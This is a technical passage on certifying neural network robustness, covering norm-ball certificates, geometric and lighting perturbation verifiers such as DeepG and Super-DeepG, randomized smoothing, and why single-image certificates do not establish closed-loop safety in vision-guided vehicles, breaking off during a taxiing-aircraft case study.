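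They also argue that a better measure of distance would be hard to find. They call a distance "aligned" if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly from one labelled example per class by giving each input the label of the nearest example, so constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. However, certificates require only that a small ball around each input contains no change of meaning. This condition is much weaker than alignment because it can hold even if some images of the same class are far away.

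### A stripe that moves by one pixel

Small balls exclude many ordinary changes. For example, an image might show a vertical white stripe on a black background, with the stripe's edges on pixel boundaries. If the stripe moves right by a fraction s of a pixel, it covers a fraction s of each pixel in the next column. Those pixels rise from 0 to s, while the pixels along the left edge fall from 1 to 1 − s, so the L∞ distance between the two images is s.

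A radius of 8/255 covers a shift of only 0.03 pixels. If the image is 224 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, turning the camera by a hundredth of a degree would move the stripe further than that. A shift of one pixel changes the edge pixels by the full range from 0 to 1, so covering it requires an L∞ ball of radius 1, which contains every possible image. No useful classifier could be robust over that ball, or even over the ball of radius 0.5 needed to cover a half-pixel shift.

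An L2 ball also covers only very small shifts. In a 32-by-32 colour image, the shift of s pixels changes 192 values by s each, a Euclidean distance of about 13.9s. A radius of 36/255 therefore covers a shift of 0.01 pixel, and a radius of 1 covers 0.07 pixel.

Sharp edges with full contrast are the worst case. If the stripe is only 0.1 brighter than its background, the L∞ radius of 8/255 covers a shift of about 0.3 pixel. The ball also includes some realistic changes, such as brightening the whole image by 3% of the range. But ordinary photographs contain enough sharp edges to make the problem serious. Sharif and colleagues show two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 photographs, each at an L∞ distance of at least 0.87 from its original. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks hardened against L∞ changes remain vulnerable to small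 rotations and shifts.

Haze is another change that takes an image outside the ball at low density. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) models haze by mixing every pixel with a single colour, so that a density of 0 leaves the image unaltered and a density of 1 hides it. White haze of density 0.03 changes a black pixel by 0.03, which is close to the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

They used an exact verifier to compare two small networks that read speed-limit signs. For each network, they found the smallest L∞ change and the lowest haze density that caused an error. The table shows three of their results:

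| Image | L∞ change, network 1A | L∞ change, network 1B | Haze, network 1A | Haze, network 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, the network that withstood the larger L∞ change tolerated less haze. On the other two images, the networks had equal L∞ results but very different tolerance to haze. Choosing a network by its certified L∞ radius can therefore mean choosing the one that copes worse with haze. The experiment covered only 30 images of a single speed limit, so it doesn't show how often the L∞ and haze rankings disagree.

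Attackers need not stay within the ball either. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defences studied abstract games not tied to any specific security problem. Mangal and colleagues summarise two such objections. The norm ball rules out changes that real attackers can make, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It also gives attackers a power they often lack, because setting every pixel independently requires complete control of the network's input.

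The problem arises with pixels, but norm balls suit some other inputs well. Paterson and colleagues note that small changes to the inputs of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks correspond to real changes in an aircraft's speed or course. A ball around one of those inputs is therefore a set of similar encounters.

### What certified accuracy predicts about new inputs

Mangal and colleagues prove a guarantee for new inputs that come from the same source as the test inputs and that an attacker then changes by at most ε. Whatever the attacker does within that limit, the network's accuracy on the changed inputs is at least its certified accuracy for that source. The theorem depends on the premise that the correct label never changes within a ball.

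Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the certified accuracy measured on a test set is likely to exceed the certified accuracy for the whole source. With n independent test inputs, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus √(ln 20 / (2n)), with 95% confidence. This margin is 12.2 percentage points for 100 inputs, 3.9 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 10,000. At that confidence level, a network with a measured certified accuracy of 63% has a true certified accuracy of at least 61.8% if it was tested on 10,000 images, but the lower bound is only 50.8% if it was tested on 100.

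Choosing a network by its test results weakens the guarantee, because part of the best network's lead may be luck. If a developer tests ten networks on the same 100 images and keeps the best, the allowance has to rise from 12.2 to 16.3 points. The developer can avoid the increase by testing the chosen network again on fresh images.

Independent samples are also hard to get from video. A thousand consecutive frames of one road contain much less information than a thousand photographs of different roads, so the formula would give an allowance that is far too small.

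A larger test set doesn't help if the source of the images changes. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 63% on clear-weather images, but 20% of the images in use show fog, for which there are no test results. The network might fail on every foggy image, so the guarantee for all images falls to 0.8 × 63%, or about 50%. The foggy share can't be determined from the certificates.

Even when the source of the inputs stays the same, certified accuracy does not show which inputs are uncertified, because it is an average over all of them. The uncertified inputs may be concentrated in one class or one kind of scene.

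### A certificate does not authenticate its input

A system can avoid relying on test data by certifying each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues prove that if an input passes this check, an attacker who can change inputs by at most ε cannot have changed the network's output. The original input lies within ε of the received one, and the certificate shows that the network gives both the same label.

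The proof fails if the attacker makes a larger change, because the ball around the received input may not contain the original. In the example network, suppose an attacker moves the input from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and the correct label is still A. The network outputs B, and the nearest input with a margin of zero is 1.75 away in the L∞ norm. The certified radius is larger than the 1.25 at the original input, so a system that requires a certified radius of 1 would accept this wrong answer.

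Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that such attacks also work on image classifiers. Their changes were large in norm but hard for people to notice, and the altered images received both a wrong label and a strong certificate. The certificates were valid, because the labels were stable around the altered images. A large certified radius is therefore no evidence that an image is genuine or that its label is correct. Ordinary changes such as haze could have the same effect without an attacker, if they moved an image deep into the region of another class.

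### The case for certifying norm balls

Mangal and colleagues accept that norm balls do not cover everything that matters, but they defend certifying robustness within a small ball as a minimal requirement for using a network where security is critical. If a meaningless change of a few colour steps can alter the label, the network must be relying on something other than the object in the picture. This is a fault even if no attacker exploits it, just as recognising dogs by the tennis balls next to them is a fault.

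On this argument, robustness is necessary but not sufficient, so the stripe and the haze do not refute it. The argument also gives a reason to certify small radii. A certificate at 8/255 covers few of the changes that occur in camera images, but it rules out a kind of error that testing seldom finds.

There is also some evidence that stable answers are more often correct. Mangal and colleagues cite Calinescu and colleagues (2022), who found that networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. This correlation supports using certificates as a warning signal, but a certified answer can still be wrong.

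Norm balls can also be defended as a basis for other guarantees. The set of rotated versions of an image is not a norm ball, but the permitted angles form an interval, which is a ball in one dimension. A verifier can therefore treat the angle as the input and the rotation as an extra first layer of the network. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) do this for rotation, hue and lighting, and report certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times larger than converting the same changes into pixel distances gives. This argument justifies the proof methods more than it does pixel balls, because the ball now limits the angle instead of the pixel values.

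Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally define similarity between images in general. One could train a second network to judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make any certificate that relied on the second network unsound.

Learned measures can still match human judgement quite well. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, which compares how a trained network responds internally to two images. Across several kinds of attack, LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with how easily people noticed the changes. But Sen and colleagues rejected every measure they tested, including one based on a network's internal values. Both results can be true, because a measure can rank most changes correctly without having a single threshold at which people always notice them. A proof needs such a threshold because it must cover every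 image on one side of it.

Similarity has no general definition, so a single certificate is unlikely to cover every harmless change. That is a weaker reason to use only pixel norms, because a developer concerned about haze or rotation can define that one change precisely without defining similarity in general.

### Where standards place these proofs

Standards bodies and regulators have begun to cover formal proofs in their guidance. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. Such a proof establishes a property only over a stated set of inputs, so whoever applies the method still has to show that the set matches the conditions of use.

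In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence that a model is stable and robust. The agency separately asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions and to show that their data represent those conditions. A norm-ball certificate can contribute to the evidence on stability, but applicants have to support their assumptions about real changes and representative inputs by other means.

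## Perturbation sets built from camera motion, lighting and generative models

Haze, rotation and many other changes to an image depend on only a few numbers, such as a density or an angle. A verifier designed for norm balls can take these numbers as inputs, as with the rotation angle in the previous section, provided it can bound every pixel as a function of them.

### What separate pixel ranges lose

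The simplest approach is to find each pixel's lowest and highest values during the change and give the verifier those ranges. This is sound, but it lets every pixel vary independently, so the verifier also has to cover images that the change can't produce.

Suppose the two inputs of the example network are pixels, and a bright spot moves from the second to the first. A parameter s runs from 0 to 1, with x₁ = s and x₂ = 2 − 2s. The hidden sums are z₁ = 2 − s and z₂ = 3s − 2, and the margin reaches its true minimum of 0.5 at both ends of the movement.

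If each pixel has its own range, x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 2. This box contains the point (1, 2), where the margin is −0.5. Even an exact verifier would report that point as a counterexample, although the spot can never be fully in both pixels at once.

If the verifier instead uses s as its input, the first ReLU is always active, because z₁ lies between 1 and 2. The second has a range of −2 to 1, which gives the upper line (z₂ + 2)/3 = s. Backward linear bounds then give

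m ≥ 2.5 − (2 − s) − s = 0.5,

which is exact.

Pixels rarely depend on the parameter so simply. The verifier usually encloses each pixel between two linear functions of the parameter, and the pixels can still vary independently between those bounds. If each pixel in the example could be up to 0.1 away from its line, the minimum margin over the enclosure would fall to 0.3. Closer bounds preserve more of the dependence between pixels.

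### Changes of light as extra layers

Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, places extra layers in front of the network that compute the altered image from the parameters. For a pixel x, a contrast change c and a brightness change b, the altered value is (1 + c)x + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs can express this limit:

ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

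Because x is a fixed number from the original image, this is an ordinary ReLU layer with inputs b and c. Changes of hue (the position of a colour on the colour wheel) can also be written with ReLUs. The table shows the largest hue change that different methods could certify on a small CIFAR-10 network, averaged over 200 test images and converted to degrees.

| What the verifier receives | Average certified change of hue |
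|---|---|
| One L∞ radius for all pixels | 0.4° |
| A separate range for each pixel | 2.8° |
| The hue, through extra layers | 24° |
| The same, with the range of hues split into parts | 108° |

A search over a grid of hues found errors at 118° on average, so the last method leaves little room for improvement. These average ranges don't show what share of images is robust to a particular change.

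DeepCert, a tool by Paterson and colleagues, verifies robustness to haze. It models each pixel as a linear function of the haze density, so the verifier Marabou can represent the change exactly and prove robustness for every density up to a limit. On the 30 speed-limit signs they verified, testing one density at a time found the same thresholds as the proofs.

For contrast and blur, they relied on testing the traffic-sign networks. Their contrast formula changes a pixel x to (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), again clipped to [0, 1]. The formula is non-linear in the strength ε, but substituting a = 1/(1 − ε) gives 0.5 + a(x − 0.5), which is linear in a. A verifier could therefore handle contrast exactly by using a as its input. Blur is harder because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights depend non-linearly on the blur's strength.

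The range allowed for a parameter still needs to be justified. At a haze density of 1, every image is the same plain colour, and two of the tested networks classified that image as one particular speed limit. These networks therefore seemed almost fully robust to haze on signs with that limit, even when the sign was no longer visible.

### Rotations, shifts and interpolated pixels

To rotate an image, a program works out where each pixel of the new image comes from in the original. That position usually lies between pixel centres, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, a method called bilinear interpolation. Each new pixel's value is then a curved function of the angle, with kinks where the position crosses from one group of four pixels to the next.

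Semantify-NN uses a similar interpolation but bounds its operations one by one, which makes the bounds loose. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a single pass certified rotations of only 0.008° on average. Mohapatra and colleagues then divided the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 parts. They computed hidden-unit ranges for every part but merged them into one relaxation per interval, which avoided most of the extra computation. This raised the average certified rotation to 10.65°, while a grid search found errors at 30.81°.

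Large ranges of rotation angles have to be split. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every mixture of them. Mixing an upright bar with the same bar turned by 90° gives a plus sign, so a single pass could certify the whole turn only if the network gave the plus sign the same label as the bar.

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) presented in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounds the whole transformation at once. One of their examples follows a single pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit turns by up to 45°, or 0.785 radians:

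1. DeepG samples five angles φ between 0.1 and 0.7 radians. The pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44 over these samples. A linear program finds the closest line that stays below all of them, 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. This line may be too high between or beyond the samples. At 45° the pixel's value is only about 0.30, but the line gives 0.36. DeepG therefore computes an upper bound on the largest error, using a limit on how fast the pixel can change. It repeatedly splits the interval of angles where the error could be largest, until the bound is accurate to within a chosen tolerance.
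3. The bound comes to 0.10, including the tolerance, so DeepG lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ. This line is below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

DeepG finds the upper line in the same way. The table compares these bounds with pixel ranges computed by interval propagation. Both methods used the same networks, splits of the parameter ranges and verifier, so the differences come from the pixel bounds. The percentages are out of the images that were correctly classified in a set of 100 test images. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing.

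| Dataset | Permitted change | Pixel ranges | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation by up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling by 5%, rotation by 5°, contrast by 5%, brightness by 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling by up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation by up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation by 2° and shearing by 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

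DeepG certified most of the MNIST digits for two-pixel shifts, although an L∞ ball large enough to contain even a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge is too large to be useful. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of the images, while a method that bounded each operation separately with linear functions certified 14%. Much of DeepG's advantage therefore comes from treating the transformation as a single function.

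Robustness to small pixel changes also helps certification. For the two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12% of images on an ordinarily trained network and 46.5% on one trained with randomly shifted images. Adding adversarial training against L∞ changes raised the share to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the gap between the two lines acts like noise in the pixel values, which this training makes the network better able to tolerate.

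### Faster bounds and narrower pieces

DeepG's linear programs and repeated splitting are slow. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, a new version that avoids both and was developed for systems that help aircraft find the runway. The paper proves that the best line always touches at least one sampled point, so Super-DeepG can try each point in turn and calculate the best slope directly, without a linear program. It also replaces the repeated splitting with a fixed grid, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels and intervals at once.

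The network classified 74 of 100 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65 of the 100 for rotations of up to 10°. Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image, while DeepG, which cannot use a GPU, took about 40 minutes.

Super-DeepG's extra speed makes it practical to divide the range of angles more finely. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead uses several line segments to bound each pixel more tightly. With the range divided into 6° pieces, the piecewise linear method certified 91 of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30°, compared with 86 for Super-DeepG. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98, all the images the network classified correctly, in 0.4 seconds each.

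*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduced FGV, a tool that divides the parameter range into extremely narrow pieces and computes plain pixel ranges, which do not depend on the parameters, for each piece. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for FGV, it certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10°, in about one second each. On the network without this training, it certified at most 23%, even when Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues divided the 20° range into ten million pieces. Super-DeepG certified 65% on the same network with 20 pieces. Narrow pieces can therefore compensate for ignoring the dependence between pixels, but in these experiments they did so only on networks trained for FGV.

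Results on harder images are still modest. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5° for a network with no special training for rotations. FGV certified 10% before it ran out of memory.

### Smoothing over the parameters

Randomized smoothing can also randomly vary a parameter such as brightness instead of adding noise to the pixels. The proof for Gaussian noise still works if two changes in a row equal a single change whose parameter is the sum of the two. For brightness this holds as long as no pixel reaches its limit, because brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3.

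If the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the top label has a probability of at least 0.99, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47. The brightness change is a single parameter, so this range does not shrink as the number of pixels grows.

Rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. For example, two 5° rotations make an image blurrier than one 10° rotation. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) handles this by checking closely spaced angles and using ordinary pixel noise to cover the small differences between the rotated images.

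Camera-motion smoothing applies the noise to the camera's position and direction. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists it, along with a variant that smooths pixels, among the methods that certify perception under structured changes. The method is difficult to use in practice because the program needs a three-dimensional model of the scene to produce views from positions other than the one where the photograph was taken. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ruled out smoothing for their aircraft application because its guarantees are not deterministic.

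### From turning the picture to moving the camera

Turning a camera around its line of sight rotates the picture, so the methods for image rotation apply. Moving it sideways shifts nearby objects further in the image than distant ones, so the verifier needs the distance to everything in the scene.

Flat surfaces are an exception because a formula called a homography relates any two views of the same surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses it to express each pixel as a function of the camera's position and direction, then derives linear bounds much as DeepG does. The paper applies the method to a network that classifies images of runways and reports practical vulnerabilities to camera motion. It still describes robustness to camera motion in general as an open problem.

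MetaRoom, a benchmark in the annual verification competition, covers 3D indoor scenes. Its designers projected a dense cloud of coloured 3D points onto images of 32 by 56 pixels, which networks sort into 20 classes. For each query, they moved or turned the virtual camera slightly and recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The verifier receives only these ranges. Kaulen and colleagues give shifts of 0.00001 metres and turns of 0.00025 degrees as examples, and Ladner and colleagues list the same values for 2026.

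A robot travelling at one metre per second moves 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds. Covering movements of up to one centimetre forwards or backwards would take 1,000 queries of this size, covering turns of up to one degree either way would take 4,000, and covering every combination of the two would take four million.

How the benchmark renders its images helps explain why the movements have to be so small. Each pixel shows the nearest point that falls within it, so its colour can change abruptly when a point crosses the pixel's edge. If 20 pixels each change colour once, at different moments, as the camera turns, it produces only 21 different images. But the pixel ranges allow more than a million combinations of old and new colours, as well as all the colours in between. MetaRoom has no version that takes the camera's position as the input, so it does not measure how much larger the movements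 could be if they were not converted to pixel ranges.

### Sets learned from examples

Some changes, such as those between summer and winter, have no simple formula. In 2020 Wong and Kolter proposed learning them from pairs of images taken before and after a change. A generator, itself a neural network, takes the original image and a short list of numbers called a latent vector and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is every image the generator can produce from the original when the latent vector is within a ball. A verifier can treat the generator followed by the classifier as a single network.

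One competition benchmark joins a generator to a classifier of MNIST digits. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the joined networks have 792 inputs. The digit takes up 784, which leaves eight for the latent vector. The verifier keeps the digit fixed and tries to prove that the classifier is right for every latent vector in the ball. The generator learned to imitate shearing, which also has an exact formula. DeepG can therefore give a stronger guarantee, because its bounds cover the real transformation.

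A proof about the joined network covers only the images that the generator can produce, so if the generator cannot reproduce a certain kind of shadow, the proof does not cover that shadow. The generator may also produce images that would never occur, or blur a digit until it looks like another one. Those images can make a query fail even when the classifier handles every real change correctly. Estornell and colleagues similarly object that a generator used in place of a camera may not give true outer bounds on what the camera can see.

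A generator may not reproduce every real alteration, but a developer can reduce this problem with data. For each of many new pairs of original and altered images, the developer checks whether some latent vector in the ball brings the generator's output within an L∞ distance r of the real altered image. The verifier then adds an L∞ ball of radius r around every generated image. If 1,000 independent pairs all pass the check, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of pairs from the same source would pass. The overall guarantee is therefore statistical. A poor generator also needs a large r, which brings back the difficulties of large pixel balls.

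### One picture, changed as a whole

Each of these certificates starts from one image, whether the changes come from a formula or a generator. The geometric methods also apply a single transformation to the whole picture, as Estornell and colleagues point out when they propose moving each object separately. A certificate for rotations of up to 10° therefore doesn't cover a scene in which a car turns and the road stays still.

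Even when the camera only rotates, the certified images differ from the ones it would take. When a program rotates a square photograph by 10°, about 7% of the new picture lies outside the original. Semantify-NN fills this area by extending the edge pixels, whereas a real camera would show parts of the scene missing from the original.

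## Why certificates for single images do not establish safe control

A camera on a moving vehicle captures a new image at every step, and the network's response to each image helps determine the next one. Whether the vehicle stays on the road depends on the whole sequence of images and on how the vehicle moves between them.

### What safety means in a closed loop

Estornell and colleagues describe a camera-guided system with the equation

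x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(o(x(t)))).

The state x(t) includes the vehicle's position, heading and speed at step t. The observation map o turns the state into an image, the controller π turns the image into a command, and f gives the next state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds disturbances to the motion. It also adds conditions such as lighting and weather, which can change the image even when the state stays the same.

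The two properties can then be written side by side:

- Local robustness at an image y means that |π(y′) − π(y)| ≤ η for every image y′ within a distance ε of y.
- Safety means that x(t) stays outside the unsafe set at every step t from 0 to T, for every permitted starting state and under all permitted conditions and disturbances.

Akinwande and colleagues also require the system to reach a set of goal states at some step. Without this requirement, a vehicle that never moves could count as a success.

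The definition of local robustness includes neither f nor o, so a verifier can certify an image without information about where the camera was, which images it could deliver next, or how the command affects the vehicle. The unsafe set consists of states, such as positions off the road, so a wrong output matters only if it helps bring the vehicle into one of them.

### A robust estimator that fails and a fragile one that works

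A simple vehicle shows that local robustness is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Let p be its distance in metres to the right of a centre line. A network estimates this distance from an image as q, and the controller steers back by a fifth of the estimate. Meanwhile the vehicle drifts 0.05 m to the right at every step:

p(t+1) = p(t) − 0.2q(t) + 0.05.

The vehicle is safe as long as it stays within 10 m of the line.

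A network that outputs 0 for every image is locally robust at every image, for every radius and with a tolerance of zero, so certificates for all the images along the vehicle's path would be valid. But the controller never steers, so a vehicle that starts on the line reaches the 10 m limit after 200 steps and then passes it.

Now suppose the estimate can be wrong by up to 5 m in either direction. Writing the error as e = p − q, the equation without the drift becomes

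p(t+1) = 0.8p(t) + 0.2e(t).

If the vehicle is within 10 m of the line, its next distance is at most 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 m, or 9.05 m with drift, so it never leaves that range. Over time it settles to within about 5.25 m of the line, because each step removes a fifth of its distance. Yet the estimate could jump by 10 m when a single pixel changes by one colour step, so the network need not be locally robust for any tolerance below 10 m.

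The same calculation shows that this controller can tolerate any error up to 9.75 m. The network that always outputs 0 has an error equal to the vehicle's distance from the line, which exceeds that limit just before the vehicle leaves the road. Safety here depends on how large the error is at the states the vehicle visits and how strongly the controller reacts to it.

Some methods leave fragile perception as it is and design the controller around it. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) use the state reported by the perception system to compute a set that contains the true state with high confidence. They build a neural network controller that provably handles this uncertainty, and test the method in simulations, including one of a car keeping its lane. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019)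 searches for runs in which perception errors lead to a violation, uses them to build a simple model of the errors, and designs a new controller for that model. After several rounds, this produced controllers for simulated lane keeping and braking that stayed safe even when perception failed.

### How many balls would cover a road?

A developer could try to certify enough images that their balls cover every view from the road. If one pixel corresponds to 0.1 m and the image contains a sharp, full-contrast edge, like the stripe in the earlier example, an L∞ radius of 8/255 covers a sideways movement of about 3 mm in either direction. Covering the 20 m between the vehicle's two limits then takes about 3,200 balls.

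The vehicle can also turn. With the camera from the stripe example, each ball covers a turn of about 0.008 degrees either way. Covering headings of up to 35 degrees to each side would require about 4,200 balls at every position, or more than 13 million in total. At one second per certificate, the proofs would take about five months on one machine, and every change in lighting that falls outside the balls would require more certificates. Softer images require fewer balls, and about 320 cover the 20 m if the edge has a tenth of full contrast.

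Even 13 million certificates would not prove the vehicle safe. The developer would have to show that the balls contain every image the camera can deliver between the recorded positions. This requires knowledge of the observation map, because a reflection might appear only at a single position between the recorded ones. The estimate at the centre of each ball would also have to be accurate.

The vehicle drifts 50 mm per step, about 16 times the distance that a ball covers, so it leaves each ball almost immediately. Small differences in the network's output have a similar effect. Changing the estimate by 0.02 m changes the next position by 4 mm, which can put the next image outside the ball around the image the developer expected.

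### Noise added to the image

Norm balls can model camera noise, which is one part of the problem. If noise changes each pixel value by at most ε, every image the camera can produce from one state, in fixed conditions, lies in the L∞ ball of radius ε around the noise-free image.

If the system certifies each image as it arrives, a certificate with radius ε and tolerance η proves that the noise has changed the estimate by at most η. If the estimate from a noise-free image is never wrong by more than E, the total error is at most E + η. The example vehicle is therefore safe if E + η is at most 9.75 m. With E = 5 m, a certificate with a tolerance of 1 m at every step limits the total error to 6 m, which is well within this bound.

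The certificate provides η but not E. For the network that always outputs 0, η is zero and E grows with the vehicle's distance from the line. Bounding E requires knowing how the network performs across states, which is the subject of research on control with imperfect perception.

### Control with a bounded perception error

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) proves safety without a formula for the camera. It assumes linear, known equations of motion and treats the perception network as a sensor that reports part of the state with some error. The error is small only near the states where the developer collected training images, but the vehicle stays near those states only if the error is small.

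Their proof resolves this circularity with four numbers:

- R is the largest error at the training states.
- S limits how fast the error can grow with distance from a training state. If the vehicle is a distance d away, its error is at most R + Sd.
- g is the controller's sensitivity, the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause over time.
- D is how far the vehicle would stray from the training states if perception were perfect.

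Together these give d ≤ D + g(R + Sd). If gS is below 1, solving for d gives

d ≤ (D + gR)/(1 − gS).

The result holds if this distance is within the range where the limit S applies. The developer can then design the controller to keep g small enough, but a controller that reacts less to perception errors also follows its planned route less closely.

In the example, an error moves the vehicle by 0.2 times the size of the error, and the effect shrinks by a fifth at each step, so g = 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 + … = 1. With perfect estimates, the drift would hold the vehicle 0.25 m from the line, so D = 0.25. Suppose that the training images all come from the centre line, where the error is at most 0.5 m, and that the error grows by at most 0.5 m for each metre away from the line. A vehicle that starts on the line then stays within (0.25 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.5 m of it. If the error can grow by 0.9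 m per metre, the limit rises to 7.5 m.

The network that always outputs 0 has no error on the line, but its error grows by exactly 1 m per metre, so S is 1. With gS = 1, the formula correctly gives no limit. A robustness certificate can't prove that S is below 1, because any upper limit on how much the output may change also holds for this network, whose output never changes. To prove that S is below 1, a developer has to show that the estimate does change as the vehicle moves, and by about the right amount.

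Dean and colleagues estimate S by taking many more images around each training state and finding the fastest growth in the error. The number of images depends on how many variables the state has, not on the number of pixels. With 100 grid points per variable, a state with two variables requires 10,000 images around each training state, and a state with four requires 100 million. Because the largest observed value may still be slightly too low, Dean and colleagues add a margin. Its size depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies, which a shadow or obstruction would violate if it made the estimate from the image jump.

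They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Two standard kinds of controller, designed without accounting for how perception errors grow, drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. The controllers designed with the condition on g stayed close to the data. Dean and colleagues also prove that, for some systems, an error function within the limit S makes the loop unstable as soon as gS reaches 1, so the condition cannot be relaxed for those systems without losing the guarantee of stability.

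A follow-up, *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), starts from a single error limit that holds throughout a region around the origin. The controller must keep the system inside that region, because the limit may not hold outside it.

### Policies that allow for the worst observation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by rewarding it for good outcomes. A deep Q-network, one common type of policy, predicts the total future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, which adds a robustness verifier to such a network. Given a norm ball around the observed state that contains the true state, CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's predicted reward over the whole ball and takes the action with the highest bound.

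Suppose the network predicts a reward of 10 for turning left and 8 for turning right, but these predictions could fall to 2 and 6 elsewhere in the ball. An ordinary policy would turn left, and CARRL would turn right. The bound guarantees that the network's prediction for turning right is at least 6 at the true state, wherever in the ball that is.

That guarantee concerns the prediction, not the reward the system will receive. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on CARRL, notes that if the predictions can differ from the true values by up to some amount, the bounds must widen by that amount. With an error of up to 3, the guaranteed value of turning right would fall from 6 to 3. A verifier cannot determine this error from the network's weights.

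The evidence that CARRL makes systems safer is therefore experimental. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, noise reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. CARRL used a ball of radius 0.05, smaller than most of the noise, so its bounds did not cover many of the observations. CARRL also reduced collisions in a collision-avoidance task.

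Two other approaches bound the total reward over a whole run. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a framework from 2020, lets an adversary replace each observation with another from a set around the true state. Its bound on the loss of total reward depends on how much the policy's choice of action can change within those sets. CROP, from 2021, uses randomized smoothing to certify the action at individual states and to derive a lower bound on a run's total reward.

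A lower bound on total reward proves safety only if every unsafe run would score below it. In a pole-balancing task where each step with the pole upright earns 1 and a fall ends the run, a guaranteed reward of 200 over 200 steps rules out a fall, but a guaranteed reward of 180 still allows one after 180 steps.

### What the taxiing study shows

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness can improve the safety of a whole system, and cite two studies of vision-guided systems. The first is DeepDECS, which combines network verification and uncertainty estimates with formal controller design, according to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). In the second, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

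The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the positions into five classes and the headings into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it mistook each class for each of the others. These frequencies replaced the camera and the network in a model of the loop, and the program PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft would break either limit.

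They also added a guard that checks each image while the system runs. The guard uses rules about the values inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after too many failures in a row. The images that passed were somewhat easier for TaxiNet:

| | All images | Images that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
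| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |

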